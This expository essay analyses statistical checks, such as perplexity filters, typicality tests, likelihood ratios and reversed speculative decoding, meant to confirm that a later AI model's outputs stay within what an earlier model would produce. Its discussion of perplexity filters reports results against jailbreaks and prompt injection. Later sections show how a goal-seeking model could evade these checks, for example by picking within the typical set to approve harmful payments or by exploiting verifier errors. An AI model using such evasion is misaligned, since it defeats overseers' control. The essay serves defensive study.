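### Scoring the worst stretch

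Improbable tokens are easier to find if the examiner doesn't average over the whole text. A windowed filter divides the text into stretches of equal length, computes the perplexity of each and compares the highest with a limit. With a window of one token, this becomes a limit on the surprisal of any single token. For the answer with one token at 10⁻⁹, and 0.5 nats for every other token, the worst window looks like this:

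| Window length in tokens | Average surprisal of the worst window, in nats | Perplexity of the worst window |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 2.02 |
| 20 | 1.51 | 4.53 |
| 10 | 2.52 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 20.7 | 1,000,000,000 |

*SCI-Defense* (2026), a system for detecting manipulated entries in AI-generated search rankings, scores text in windows of ten tokens so that a long, natural description doesn't dilute a short string of odd text. It uses the smallest version of GPT-2 for scoring, so the check takes very little compute. However, it covers only the first 1,024 tokens and misses odd text after that point.

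*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of sentences that differ at a crucial word and scores each token by the inverse of its probability, so an improbable word appears as a large spike. It makes no difference whether a threshold on single tokens uses this score or surprisal, because both put the tokens in the same order.

Smaller windows cause more false alarms because surprisal varies from token to token rather than staying at 0.5 nats. Most tokens are nearly certain and a few are quite surprising, so even the earlier model's own answers contain some windows that exceed the limit. If 1% of ordinary ten-token windows exceed it and windows vary independently, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The examiner therefore has to calibrate the limit on the most surprising window in each whole answer, using answers about as long as the text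 under test.

Jain and colleagues measured how often perplexity filters flagged ordinary instructions. On average, the filter that scored ten-token windows flagged 9% of them, and the filter that scored whole prompts flagged 6%. For one model, the windowed filter flagged 16%. Shi and colleagues add that code, web addresses and mathematics may have naturally high perplexity, so one limit and one window length may not suit every topic.

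With a threshold on single-token probability, the examiner can bound the false alarm rate without calibration. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the rule rejects any text containing a token whose probability is below ε. At each position, the tokens below ε have a combined probability of less than 100,000 × ε. A 1,000-token answer from the earlier model is therefore rejected with a probability of less than 10⁸ × ε, so setting ε to 10⁻¹⁰ keeps the false alarm rate below 1%.

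This setting is too loose to reject the token at 10⁻⁹, though, and would even pass an answer made up entirely of such tokens. The bound is pessimistic, and calibrating on samples would usually permit a stricter limit. But any limit on single tokens allows a text in which every token is barely acceptable, so the examiner also needs a limit on the average.

### The record of perplexity filters

Most of the evidence on perplexity filters comes from computer security, where developers use them to screen what goes into a model. Some of the best-known jailbreaks of 2023 added a string of machine-optimised gibberish to a harmful request, to get a model to do something its developer had trained it to refuse. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) describes an early filter by Alon and Kamfonas, who found that nearly 90% of such strings had a perplexity above 1,000 under a reference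 model. Because a simple limit also flagged harmless prompts, they trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together.

Jain and colleagues tested their filters on the same kind of attack with five open models, most of them with about 7 billion parameters. The whole-prompt filter missed 1% of the attacks on one model and none on the others, and the windowed filter missed none. They also tried to lower the perplexity of the attack strings. The strings then got past the whole-prompt filter almost every time and the windowed one about a fifth of the time, but lost most of their effect on the model. Jain and colleagues attributed this to the weakness of the text optimisers then available and left open whether better ones would succeed.

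They considered the false alarms too frequent for a filter that discards flagged prompts, and suggested sending those prompts to other defences instead. Under a rule about earlier models, the developer can simply replace a rejected output with a fresh one from the earlier model, so a false alarm lowers quality somewhat but creates no new risk.

Shi and colleagues tested a similar filter against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email. The filter's performance depended strongly on the type of text. On early versions of Gemini 1.5, it detected 75% of machine-optimised gibberish with no false alarms on one model, and 68% with 1% false alarms on another. When the attackers had optimised the gibberish on a different model, the filter detected 90% with 0.6% false alarms. A window of 20 tokens gave the best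 balance, detecting 81% with no false alarms and 90.5% with between 0.5% and 1% false alarms.

Shi and colleagues give no detection rates for readable text, but they report that it caused no significant spikes in perplexity and that the filter performed poorly. With the filter set to 1% false alarms, the most successful readable attack against Gemini 2.0 worked in 99.8% of cases, compared with 100% without the filter. For another type of readable attack, the best success rate fell from 97% to 65%.

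The best gibberish attack also still worked in 98% of cases. This is consistent with the detection rates because those describe an older model and cover many strings, while the success rate is for the single best string of its type. An attacker who can try many strings needs only one that the filter misses. Attacks developed with the filter in place succeeded in 62–75% of cases. For two of the three types of attack, this success rate was lower than before, and Shi and colleagues suspect that the filter made good attacks harder to find without making the model much safer.

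Fluent text can pass a perplexity filter even when nobody has tried to evade it. In tests by Pratap and colleagues, a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak prompts.

A later model's outputs are much more like these fluent prompts than like gibberish, because language models are trained to write predictable text. The high detection rates for gibberish are therefore of little use in judging a later model's work. Fluent text written to pass a perplexity filter does pass, and a later model rewarded for passing could learn to write such text. A pass is evidence that the text contains no long stretch to which the earlier model assigns low probability, but not that the earlier model would have chosen the same recommendation, payment or line of code.

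### When another model's text is less surprising than one's own

A perplexity limit also relies on a model giving its own text lower perplexity than other models' text, which does not always hold. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that all but two of the scoring models gave their own reasoning a higher average perplexity than they gave other models' reasoning, on 120 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces.

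A short calculation explains how this can happen. For any output, the surprisal under the earlier model equals the surprisal under the later model plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

−log p(y) = −log q(y) + log [q(y) / p(y)].

Averaging over the later model's outputs turns the first term on the right into the later model's entropy and the second into the KL divergence. The average surprisal of the later model's texts under the earlier model is therefore

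entropy of q + KL(q ‖ p).

The average surprisal of the earlier model's own texts is the entropy of p. For the later model's texts, it is the later model's entropy plus its divergence from p, so they are less surprising on average whenever that sum is less than the entropy of p. In the three-colour language, a later model that always writes red has an entropy of zero and a divergence of 0.22 nats per token. Its texts therefore have an average surprisal of 0.22 nats per token under the earlier model, compared with 0.64 for the earlier model's own texts.

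Differences in entropy of this size are common. Yang and colleagues found that training a base model into an assistant typically reduced its branching factor by a factor of two to five, which corresponds to a fall in entropy of 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token. If the earlier model is a base model and the later one is an assistant, the assistant's lower entropy can offset a large divergence between them.

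The later model's lower entropy can exactly offset its divergence from the earlier model. Suppose the earlier model's 1,000-token answers have an entropy of 500 nats, while the later model's have an entropy of 300 nats and a divergence of 200 nats from the earlier model. Both models' answers then have an average surprisal of 500 nats under the earlier model, which is a perplexity of about 1.65. But a typical answer from the later model is about 10⁸⁷ times as probable under the later model as under the earlier one. A perplexity limit cannot detect this difference, however carefully the examiner calibrates it, because the calculation uses only the earlier model's probabilities.

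## Is the typical set a better test?

An upper limit on perplexity still lets through texts that are far too predictable, such as the memorised software licence offered as a soup recipe. One remedy is to add a lower limit, so that a text passes only if its average surprisal is close to the earlier model's entropy. The texts that pass make up the model's typical set, which contains nearly every long text the model writes.

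### A thousand tosses of a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most likely single sequence is 1,000 heads, but its probability is only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so nobody should expect to see it. The number of tails has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 9.5, so about 97% of sequences sampled this way contain between 80 and 120 tails. Any particular sequence with 100 tails has a probability near 10⁻¹⁴¹, far below that of all heads. Samples usually have close to 100 tails only because so many possible sequences do.

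A head has a surprisal of 0.152 bits and a tail 3.322 bits. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.469 bits per toss. A string of 1,000 tosses with 100 tails has exactly this average surprisal, while a string of all heads averages 0.152 bits.

The general result is the asymptotic equipartition theorem. Let H be the entropy per toss and ε any small tolerance. As the number of tosses n grows, the probability that a sample y satisfies

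| −(1/n) log₂ p(y) − H | < ε

approaches one. Each typical string then has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿᴴ, and since together they hold almost all the probability, there must be about 2ⁿᴴ of them. For the biased coin this is 2⁴⁶⁹, or about 10¹⁴¹.

That is still a tiny share of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, about one in 10¹⁶⁰. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) explains that the share shrinks exponentially with length unless all symbols are equally likely. With a fair coin, every string has the same surprisal, so every string is typical and passes the test. The test therefore becomes weaker as the earlier model's choices become closer to equally likely.

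### A version for language models

A language model's probabilities change with every token, unlike a coin's, which are the same at every toss. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) found that total surprisal varied substantially between individual works of fiction. A single entropy value may therefore suit some texts and not others.

*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing each text's average surprisal with the average expected for that text. The expected surprisal at each position is the entropy of the model's probability distribution for the next token. The paper proves that as a text written by the model gets longer, its average surprisal converges to the average of these entropies. This holds however tokens depend on earlier ones, because the gap between a token's surprisal and its expected surprisal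 averages zero whatever came before, so the gaps largely cancel over a long text.

The test has four steps.

1. The examiner runs the earlier model over the text. At each position n, this gives the surprisal of the actual token, the entropy Hₙ of the model's distribution and the variance Vₙ of surprisal under that distribution.
2. Averaging over the N tokens gives the text's average surprisal, l, and its average entropy, h.
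3. The expected spread of the difference is λ = (1/N) √(V₁ + … + V_N).
4. The test statistic is (l − h)/λ, the number of standard deviations by which the text is too surprising or too predictable.

Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, limits how often the model's own texts stray:

Pr( |l − h| > αλ ) ≤ 1/α².

To guarantee at most 1% false alarms, the examiner has to set α to 10. The 1,000-token answers used to calibrate the perplexity limit have a mean surprisal of 0.5 nats per token and a standard deviation of 1, so λ is 0.032 nats and averages from 0.18 to 0.82 would pass. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an α of 2.6 is enough, and the range narrows to between 0.42 and 0.58. Mudireddy and colleagues argue for the bound on false alarms only informally, because λ depends on the text. The version they prove uses the variance averaged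 over all the model's texts.

They tested the theorem on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, drawing each token from the 100 most probable. GPT-2 wrote texts of 512 tokens and Llama texts of up to 10,240. In the examples they show, chosen from a few hundred runs, average surprisal consistently stayed within two standard deviations of average entropy. Some of the longest texts were repetitive and ungrammatical, but their average surprisal still converged. Yang and colleagues confirmed the convergence on Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the spread fell sharply within the first ten tokens.

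By contrast, an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro were several standard deviations too surprising for Llama. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several standard deviations too predictable. The *Alice* excerpt had an average entropy of only 0.11 bits per token, and Llama gave roughly 99% probability to each correct next token. Mudireddy and colleagues conclude that Llama had memorised the passage. They add that Llama would hardly ever reproduce it in full by random sampling, since at 99% per token it would go wrong after about 100 tokens.

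These are a handful of texts, and the paper gives no error rates. It also does not establish how much the typical sets of different models overlap. The test would reject nearly everything the later model writes if the sets barely overlap, and accept nearly everything if the later model's set lies inside the earlier one's.

### What the licence does to this test

Comparing a text's total surprisal with its expected surprisal can hide an unlikely passage, as the software licence shows. Its first ten tokens had a total surprisal of 60 nats, and each of the other 990 had 0.01. Suppose the expected surprisal of the first ten tokens is 1 nat each, and at each later position the model gives 99% probability to the right token and 1% to a single alternative. The opening is then 50 nats more surprising than expected. Each later position has an expected surprisal of 0.056 nats, so the rest of the text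 is about 45 nats less surprising than expected, which nearly cancels the excess from the opening.

The two deviations nearly cancel, leaving a difference of about 5 nats. The standard deviation is about 15, so the licence passes easily. Without the improbable opening, it would be three standard deviations too predictable and would fail, much as the *Alice* excerpt did.

A test that uses one fixed entropy, calibrated on the earlier model's recipes, rejects the licence because the licence's average surprisal is 0.07 nats instead of 0.5. But a fixed entropy has the same problem as before, that exam answers and stories need different limits. An examiner could require a text to pass both versions of the test.

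### Typicality tests on images

Most of the evidence on this test comes from image models, where the same puzzle arose. A model called Glow, trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, gives higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images, yet it never generates anything like a house number. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggested that the house numbers lie outside the model's typical set, as a run of all heads does for the coin.

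Their test averages the surprisal of a batch of images and measures how far that average is from an estimate of the model's entropy. To set the threshold, they drew many random batches from held-out images of the same kind as the training images, and chose a distance that 99% of these batches fell within. The table shows how often the test flagged batches from other collections. It flagged at most 5% of batches of the same kind as the training images.

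| Model and training images | Other images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, house numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | handwritten digits | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

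Larger batches usually help because they make the averages more precise. They don't help in the last row, where letters and clothing have almost the same range of surprisal under the model. They also don't help when a later model's lower entropy exactly offsets its divergence from the earlier model.

Nalisnick and colleagues show that with large enough batches their test detects any other source unless that source's typical set lies inside the model's own. They add that a model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, which is more likely to contain another source's. Similar sources are also hard to separate. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches from the related CIFAR-100, even with 150 images per batch. A later model trained by the same company on much of the same data may resemble its predecessor at least as closely as CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10.

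A rule about outputs has to judge them one at a time, and typicality tests have a poor record on single samples. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that nobody had yet made typicality work on single samples for general kinds of data. They tried a two-sided test, which flags an image if its likelihood is far from the median in either direction. Across six pairs of image collections, using models that generate an image piece by piece, the test's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.93, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A one-sided test for low likelihood did worse on five of the six pairs, with an AUC as low as 0.05.

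One reason they give is that theorems guaranteeing a narrow typical set covered only special kinds of distribution. The theorem of Mudireddy and colleagues removes this obstacle for long texts, but only when the expected surprisal is recomputed for each text, and the licence passes that version of the test. Later results on images are mixed. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a variant based on how steeply the likelihood changes around an image does well on several benchmarks, but also cites theoretical work showing that such methods miss certain kinds of outsider.

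### Requiring every token to be typical

The licence passes because a surprising opening offsets a predictable remainder. In *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), Meister, Pimentel and colleagues define a stricter set that doesn't allow this. A text is locally typical if every token's surprisal is within a tolerance ε of the entropy at that position. They argue that people write this way, avoiding words that carry far more or far less information than a reader would expect from the context. In human-written text, the differences between surprisal and entropy did cluster around zero.

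Locally typical sampling applies the idea of a typical set to text generation. At each position, it ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to the entropy, keeps the closest ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, and samples from those. In a story-writing experiment, its stories received average human ratings of 4.13 to 4.15, compared with 4.09 to 4.13 for top-p sampling. Their repetition score was 0.30 or 0.31, compared with 0.35 for top-k sampling and 0.28 for human stories.

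The method can discard the most probable token. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.3 and 700 others have 0.001 each. The entropy is 5.2 nats. The common token has a surprisal of 1.2 nats and the rare ones 6.9, so the rare ones are closer to the entropy. If the sampler keeps only the closest tokens that make up 60% of the probability, it never picks the common token. An earlier model deployed with this sampler would give zero probability to some texts that seem the most natural for it.

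Local typicality fails as a test of whether the earlier model could have written something, even for the coin. A head's surprisal differs from the entropy by 0.32 bits, and a tail's differs by 2.85. No string passes if the tolerance is below 0.32, and every string passes if it is above 2.85. Between those values, only the all-heads string passes, and the coin almost never produces it. A random source produces surprising symbols at roughly the expected rate, so a test that rejects any string containing one rejects the source's own samples.

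### A string with all its tails at the end

A text can have exactly the right average and still look nothing like a sample. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, 900 heads followed by 100 tails is as probable as any other sequence of 1,000 flips with 100 tails, so it is in the middle of the typical set. But its tails form a single group, while in an ordinary sample they fall into about 90 separate groups.

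Counting groups would expose this string, but not one in which every tenth toss is a tail. An examiner who also checks the spacing between tails can still miss a string whose tails fall at places computed from the digits of π. Wang, Dai and colleagues give a similar example for images, a sequence that alternates between two numbers. Its average is exactly what the typicality test requires, but each value equals the one two places earlier. Their own test looks for such correlations and detects this one.

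A text made of repetition and gibberish can pass a typical-set test for a language model. For example, if a 1,000-token text has 950 tokens of a repeated phrase at 0.01 nats each and 50 tokens of gibberish at 9.8 nats each, it averages about 0.5 nats per token and passes a test against a fixed entropy of 0.5. A typical text can also be false, because no term in a model's training objective refers to the world (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*).

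Nearly all of the earlier model's long texts pass a typicality test, so failing is strong evidence that a text came from elsewhere. Passing is much weaker evidence that the earlier model wrote it, because the test checks only a single average.

### Randomness deficiency

There is an ideal test that looks for every pattern at once. Orderly strings seem suspicious even when they are as probable as any other, and the mathematician Laplace explained this by noting that irregular strings vastly outnumber regular ones. Andrei Kolmogorov later made "regular" precise as "having a short description". The complexity K(y) of a string y is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. As Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, explains, the randomness deficiency of y under a distribution p is its surprisal minus this length:

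d(y) = −log₂ p(y) − K(y).

A model's own samples rarely have a large deficiency. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) proves this for a fair coin. A string of 1,000 fair tosses has a surprisal of 1,000 bits. There are fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 980 bits, so they can print fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. So fewer than one string in 2²⁰ (about a million) has a deficiency above 20 bits.

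The argument extends to any distribution. Programs must be written so that none is the beginning of another, which ensures that the sum of 2^(−K(y)) over all strings is at most 1. The average of 2^(d(y)) over samples from p is

Σ p(y) × 2^(−log₂ p(y) − K(y)) = Σ 2^(−K(y)) ≤ 1.

A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 exceeds 2ᵏ with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. A sample from p therefore has a deficiency above k bits with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. The condition on programs is essential. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) includes a letter to Kolmogorov pointing out that without this condition, ordinary samples from an uneven distribution could have high deficiency.

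The next table shows the definition applied to the biased coin, assuming a programming language in which the simplest patterns take 30 bits and the pattern based on π takes 100.

| String of 1,000 tosses | In the typical set? | Surprisal, bits | Shortest program, bits | Deficiency, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample with 100 tails | yes | 469 | about 469 | about 0 |
| All heads | no | 152 | 30 | 122 |
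| 900 heads, then 100 tails | yes | 469 | 30 | 439 |
| 100 tails at places computed from π | yes | 469 | 100 | 369 |
| Ordinary sample from a fair coin, 500 tails | no | 1,737 | about 1,000 | about 737 |

With a limit of 20 bits, the test passes the ordinary sample and rejects the other four. The biased coin itself has about a 10⁻¹³² chance of producing a string with a deficiency of 439 bits or more. *Algorithmic Chaos* states the general principle that, when strings are drawn with equal probability from a set, a string with a small deficiency has every simply described property that nearly all members of the set share. Passing this test is therefore equivalent to passing all simple statistical tests together.

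For a rule about earlier models, the program should be given both the prompt and the earlier model. Otherwise ordinary knowledge of language, which the model already contains, would count towards the length of the description.

No algorithm can compute K. A computer can search for ever shorter programs that print a text, but in general it can't establish that it has found the shortest. Each program it finds gives an upper limit on K and so a lower limit on the deficiency. The examiner can therefore prove that a text is suspicious but can't prove that it isn't, so the test can't provide the grounds for approval that a safety rule needs.

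*The Equivalence of Sampling and Searching* (Aaronson, 2010) shows that the definition becomes computable if it counts only programs that run within a fixed amount of memory. The guarantee then covers only sources with limited computing power, and searching all the short programs would still take far too long for any real text.

Ordinary compression software gives a crude estimate, since a compressed file is a description. One test that Wang, Dai and colleagues tried on images compares a model's likelihood with the likelihood implied by a general image compressor such as PNG. On the same six pairs, with the same kind of model, its AUC ranged from 0.39 to 1.00. Gács notes that the deficiency is a likelihood ratio between a universal alternative and p, so an examiner who has the later model can use that model's probabilities as a computable substitute for the universal alternative.

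### Choosing within the typical set

All these tests assume that a text that resembles a random sample is one. But a later model may choose its text deliberately, and the typical set contains many texts it could choose. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) describes typical strings as a list in which each entry takes nH bits to identify. For the coin, choosing an entry takes 469 yes-or-no decisions, compared with 1,000 for choosing any possible string.

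The tolerance adds to this freedom. About 2⁴⁶⁴ strings have exactly 100 tails, but about 2⁵²⁵ pass if the test accepts anything from 80 to 120 tails. The coin seldom produces strings with close to 120 tails, but a chooser can pick them whenever they are useful.

Suppose each toss is a payment decision, where heads means "approve" and tails means "hold for review", and the earlier model holds a random tenth of payments. A later model that holds exactly 100 out of 1,000 has the right average surprisal whichever 100 it picks, so it can approve every payment that serves its goal and hold 100 others.

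The branching factor roughly measures how much choice a language model has at each token. Yang and colleagues estimate the effective number of texts a model can write by raising the branching factor to the power of the text's length. At a branching factor of 1.25, which is in the range they measured for exam answers, there are about 10⁹⁷ effective answers of 1,000 tokens. At 2.2, near the bottom of the range for stories, there are about 10³⁴² effective texts of that length. Training a base model into an assistant can cut the branching factor at the start of an answer from 12 to 1.2. An assistant is therefore a stricter standard than its base model, but it still allows an enormous number of answers.

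In general, a text can carry a hidden message even when the distribution of such texts matches the model's exactly.

Randomness deficiency limits some of this freedom. If a short rule determines all 1,000 payment decisions, such as holding only payments to certain suppliers, a short program can reproduce them from the list of requests, and the deficiency is large. But a later model can approve 20 payments that serve its goal and decide the rest at random with the earlier model's probabilities. The earlier model would approve all 20 about 12% of the time, so always approving them adds only about 3 bits to the deficiency. The decisions pass the ideal test even if those 20 payments cause all the harm.

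In theory, repeated use would eventually reveal such a preference. Aaronson proves that if a program reliably passes the ideal test on a long series of outputs as a whole, its outputs must on average come from nearly the right distribution. The total KL divergence over the series is at most slightly more than the program's length. For a later model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, that length could be as much as 16 trillion bits, so the theorem would guarantee an average divergence of less than about one bit per answer only after about 16 trillion answers.

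## Can each token be checked against both models?

Most of the tests so far use only the earlier model's probabilities, so a later model can pass them by choosing a text for its own purposes and keeping it ordinary. An examiner who can run both models can also compute the likelihood ratio, q(y)/p(y), which measures how strongly the text y suggests that the later model wrote it. If the two models were equally likely authors to begin with, a ratio of 100 means the later one is 100 times as likely to have written the text.

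The earlier model's own texts seldom have a large ratio. Their average ratio is

Σ p(y) × q(y)/p(y) = Σ q(y) ≤ 1,

where the sums cover every text the earlier model can write. If a share s of its texts had a ratio of at least c, those texts alone would add at least s × c to the average, so s can be at most 1/c. This is Markov's inequality. With a limit of 100, the test rejects at most 1% of the earlier model's own texts.

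Statisticians call this kind of quantity an e-value, meaning that it is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) derives tests from the same inequality. According to *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021), the statistician Richard Royall called the limit on misleading likelihood ratios a universal bound.

The bound doesn't depend on length, so it avoids the main difficulty with a minimum probability. A 1,000-token answer might have a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰ under the earlier model and e⁻⁴⁹⁸ under the later one. Both are too small to interpret, but their ratio is e², or about 7.4, so the answer passes. The ratio also detects the later model whose low entropy exactly offset its divergence from the earlier one, which no perplexity limit could do.

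A text can pass even if the earlier model was very unlikely to write it, because a pass only shows that the later model was not much more likely to do so. For example, if both models write twelve blues once in a trillion texts, the ratio is 1 and the text passes.

### Following the ratio through a text

The ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so the examiner can update it as each token arrives. You can think of the running product as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with one coin. Before each token, the gambler bets all the money, dividing it among the possible next tokens in proportion to the later model's probabilities, q, and is paid at odds set by the earlier model's probabilities, p. Each token therefore multiplies the money by q/p. If the earlier model is writing the text, the odds are fair and the gambler can't expect to gain.

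Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to work from 1939, extends the 1/c bound to this running product. If the earlier model wrote the text, the probability that the product ever reaches c is at most 1/c. The examiner can therefore stop an output as soon as the product reaches 100 and still interrupt at most 1% of the earlier model's texts.

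The same calculation can run across many separate decisions. The model that approved every payment has a ratio of only 1.25 on each decision, but the product exceeds 100 at the 21st approval. If the earlier model would hold a random tenth of payments and another model decides every payment by a fixed plan, each approval multiplies the ratio by 1.11 and each hold multiplies it by 10. The ratio reaches 100 by the 44th decision at the latest, even if the model holds exactly the right number overall and so stays in the typical set. But the model that always approves 20 chosen payments and otherwise decides like the earlier model reaches a ratio of just 8.2, so it passes the check.

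The 1/c bound often overstates the rate of false rejections. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes that the true rate can be well below the bound, which makes a lower limit possible. In the three-colour language, with the later model that gives each colour a probability of one third, a limit of 100 rejects 0.09% of the earlier model's ten-word texts and 56% of the later model's. Lowering the limit to 41 raises these rates to 0.6% and 79%. At twenty words, a limit of 100 already rejects 91% of the later model's texts.

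### Both sets of probabilities have to be right

An error in p can invalidate the bound. A consistent error of 0.01 nats per token would hardly change perplexity, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10 nats and changes the ratio by a factor of 22,000. If the examiner scores the text under a truncated sampler, a single excluded token makes the ratio infinite.

Even if q is wrong, the test still rejects at most 1% of the earlier model's texts, because the proof works for any probability distribution that the examiner fixes before seeing the text. But the error makes the test worse at detecting the later model's texts. Suppose a developer has the later model write 1,000 answers and releases the one with the best score. Because q describes a single attempt, the released answer may be up to 1,000 times as probable as q(y), and the test then understates the ratio by the same factor. Any selection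 after sampling, whether by a person, a program or the model itself, has to be included in q.

### Speculative decoding

Engineers already compare two models token by token in speculative decoding, a method for making large models faster. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) uses a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. A large model takes about as long to score a handful of given tokens as to write one, so every accepted token saves time. In one example, the large model needed nine runs for a sentence of 38 tokens. On translation and summarisation, the best set-ups made an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times as fast.

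Applying the method to the rule about earlier models means reversing the usual roles, so that the later, stronger model drafts and the earlier model verifies. This makes generation slower instead of faster, but the mathematics holds for any two models. Each drafted token goes through these steps.

1. The later model draws a token v from its distribution q.
2. The verifier accepts v with probability min(1, p(v)/q(v)). It always accepts a token that the earlier model finds at least as likely as the later one does.
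3. If it rejects v, it draws a replacement from the earlier model's unmet share: it takes p − q for every token where that is positive, and rescales these numbers to add up to 1.

*Trees from Marginals* (2026) describes the second step as a likelihood ratio test. Unlike the test with a fixed limit, this one makes a partly random decision. For the three-colour models, it works out as follows.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
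|---|---|---|---|
| Later model drafts it | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Chance of acceptance once drafted | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Drafted and accepted | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Added as a replacement | 0.467 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The totals exactly match the earlier model's probabilities. A token is drafted and accepted with probability q × min(1, p/q), which is the smaller of p and q. When p is larger, replacement adds the difference. Each token's total probability is therefore p, whatever probabilities the later model uses to draft. Because this is true at every position, whole texts also have the same probabilities as under the earlier model.

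Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAssumption*, had a language model write out this proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One stated assumption is that both models are distributions over the same finite vocabulary, which fails if their tokenizers differ. They did the same for 26 speculative methods and proved that eight published ones reproduce the verifier's distribution exactly, which had been claimed without proof for five of them.

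Exact verification enforces the rule perfectly. If the later model writes twelve blues once in a million texts and the earlier model once in a trillion, the verified system writes them once in a trillion. But verification is useless for getting better work out of the later model. If the earlier model solves 30% of a set of problems and the later one 80%, the verified system solves 30%, even though the developer has paid for both models.

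The verifier accepts more draft tokens when the two models' distributions overlap more. The acceptance rate at each position is the sum of the smaller of p and q over all tokens, which is 53% for the colours. According to *Trees from Marginals*, no exact method that drafts one token at a time can achieve a higher rate. Leviathan and colleagues measured 74% for a pair of dialogue models with 137 billion and 8 billion parameters. The formula is symmetric, so swapping the models' roles doesn't change the rate at a given position. If each token independently had a 74% chance of acceptance, a 300-token draft would be accepted in full about once in 10³⁹ attempts.

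### How exactness fails

Even small departures from the procedure let the later model influence the output again. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the replacement step needs both models' full distributions, and that a common shortcut draws the replacement from p instead. In the three-colour example, this shortcut raises the probability of green from 0.10 to 0.147. If the developer instead has the later model redraft until a token is accepted, it rises to 0.19. Redrafting distorts the output much more when the models hardly overlap. At an acceptance rate of 1%, a token can become 100 times as likely as it is under the earlier model.

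The verifier also has to use the probability with which the drafter actually proposes each token. *JetSpec++* (2026) gives an example in which the drafter assigns a token probability 0.9 and the verifier assigns it 0.6. If the drafter always proposes its top token, the true proposal probability is 1, and a verifier that uses 0.9 accepts the token about 67% of the time instead of 60%. That error is small, but a larger one can give the later model full control of the output. Suppose the later model always drafts green, while the verifier's calculation assumes that it samples colours with the earlier model's probabilities. The computed ratio is then always 1, so the verifier accepts every green. The later model must also have no access to the random numbers that decide acceptance, because if it could predict them, it could time its drafts to pass.

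### Relaxed rules

Exact verification rejects many useful drafts, so engineers have devised looser rules to gain speed. These rules would also let a later model keep some of its advantage. They fall into two main groups, depending on whether they use the drafter's probability.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Medusa*, introduced typical acceptance, which ignores it. The verifier accepts a token v if

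p(v) > min(ε, δ × e^(−H)),

where H is the entropy of the earlier model's distribution at that position, and ε and δ are settings. Cai and colleagues reason that fairly probable tokens make sense, and that more continuations are reasonable when the model is uncertain. They set δ to the square root of ε. With ε at 0.15, a token needs a probability above 15% where the model is confident, but only 0.8% where its uncertainty equals a choice among 50 equally likely words. Unlike the local typicality test, this rule never rejects a token for being too predictable.

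They chose it partly because, in their account, exact verification can reject drafts even when the two models agree perfectly. That can happen if one draws a token from each model and compares them, but the rule above always gives identical models a ratio of 1, so it rejects nothing. Their other reason was that matching the verifier's distribution is usually unnecessary. That may be right for a writing assistant, but a rule about what an earlier model would have produced needs to match that model's distribution.

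Other rules also check whether a token belongs to an allowed set. SpecCascade allows any token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. *Speculative Knowledge Distillation* (2024), a training method in which a small model learns from a larger one, allows any of the larger model's K most probable tokens. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) shows that many such rules reject a token exactly when its probability under the verifier is at or below some cutoff. TensorRT-LLM and SGLang, two popular libraries for running models, offer relaxed rules.

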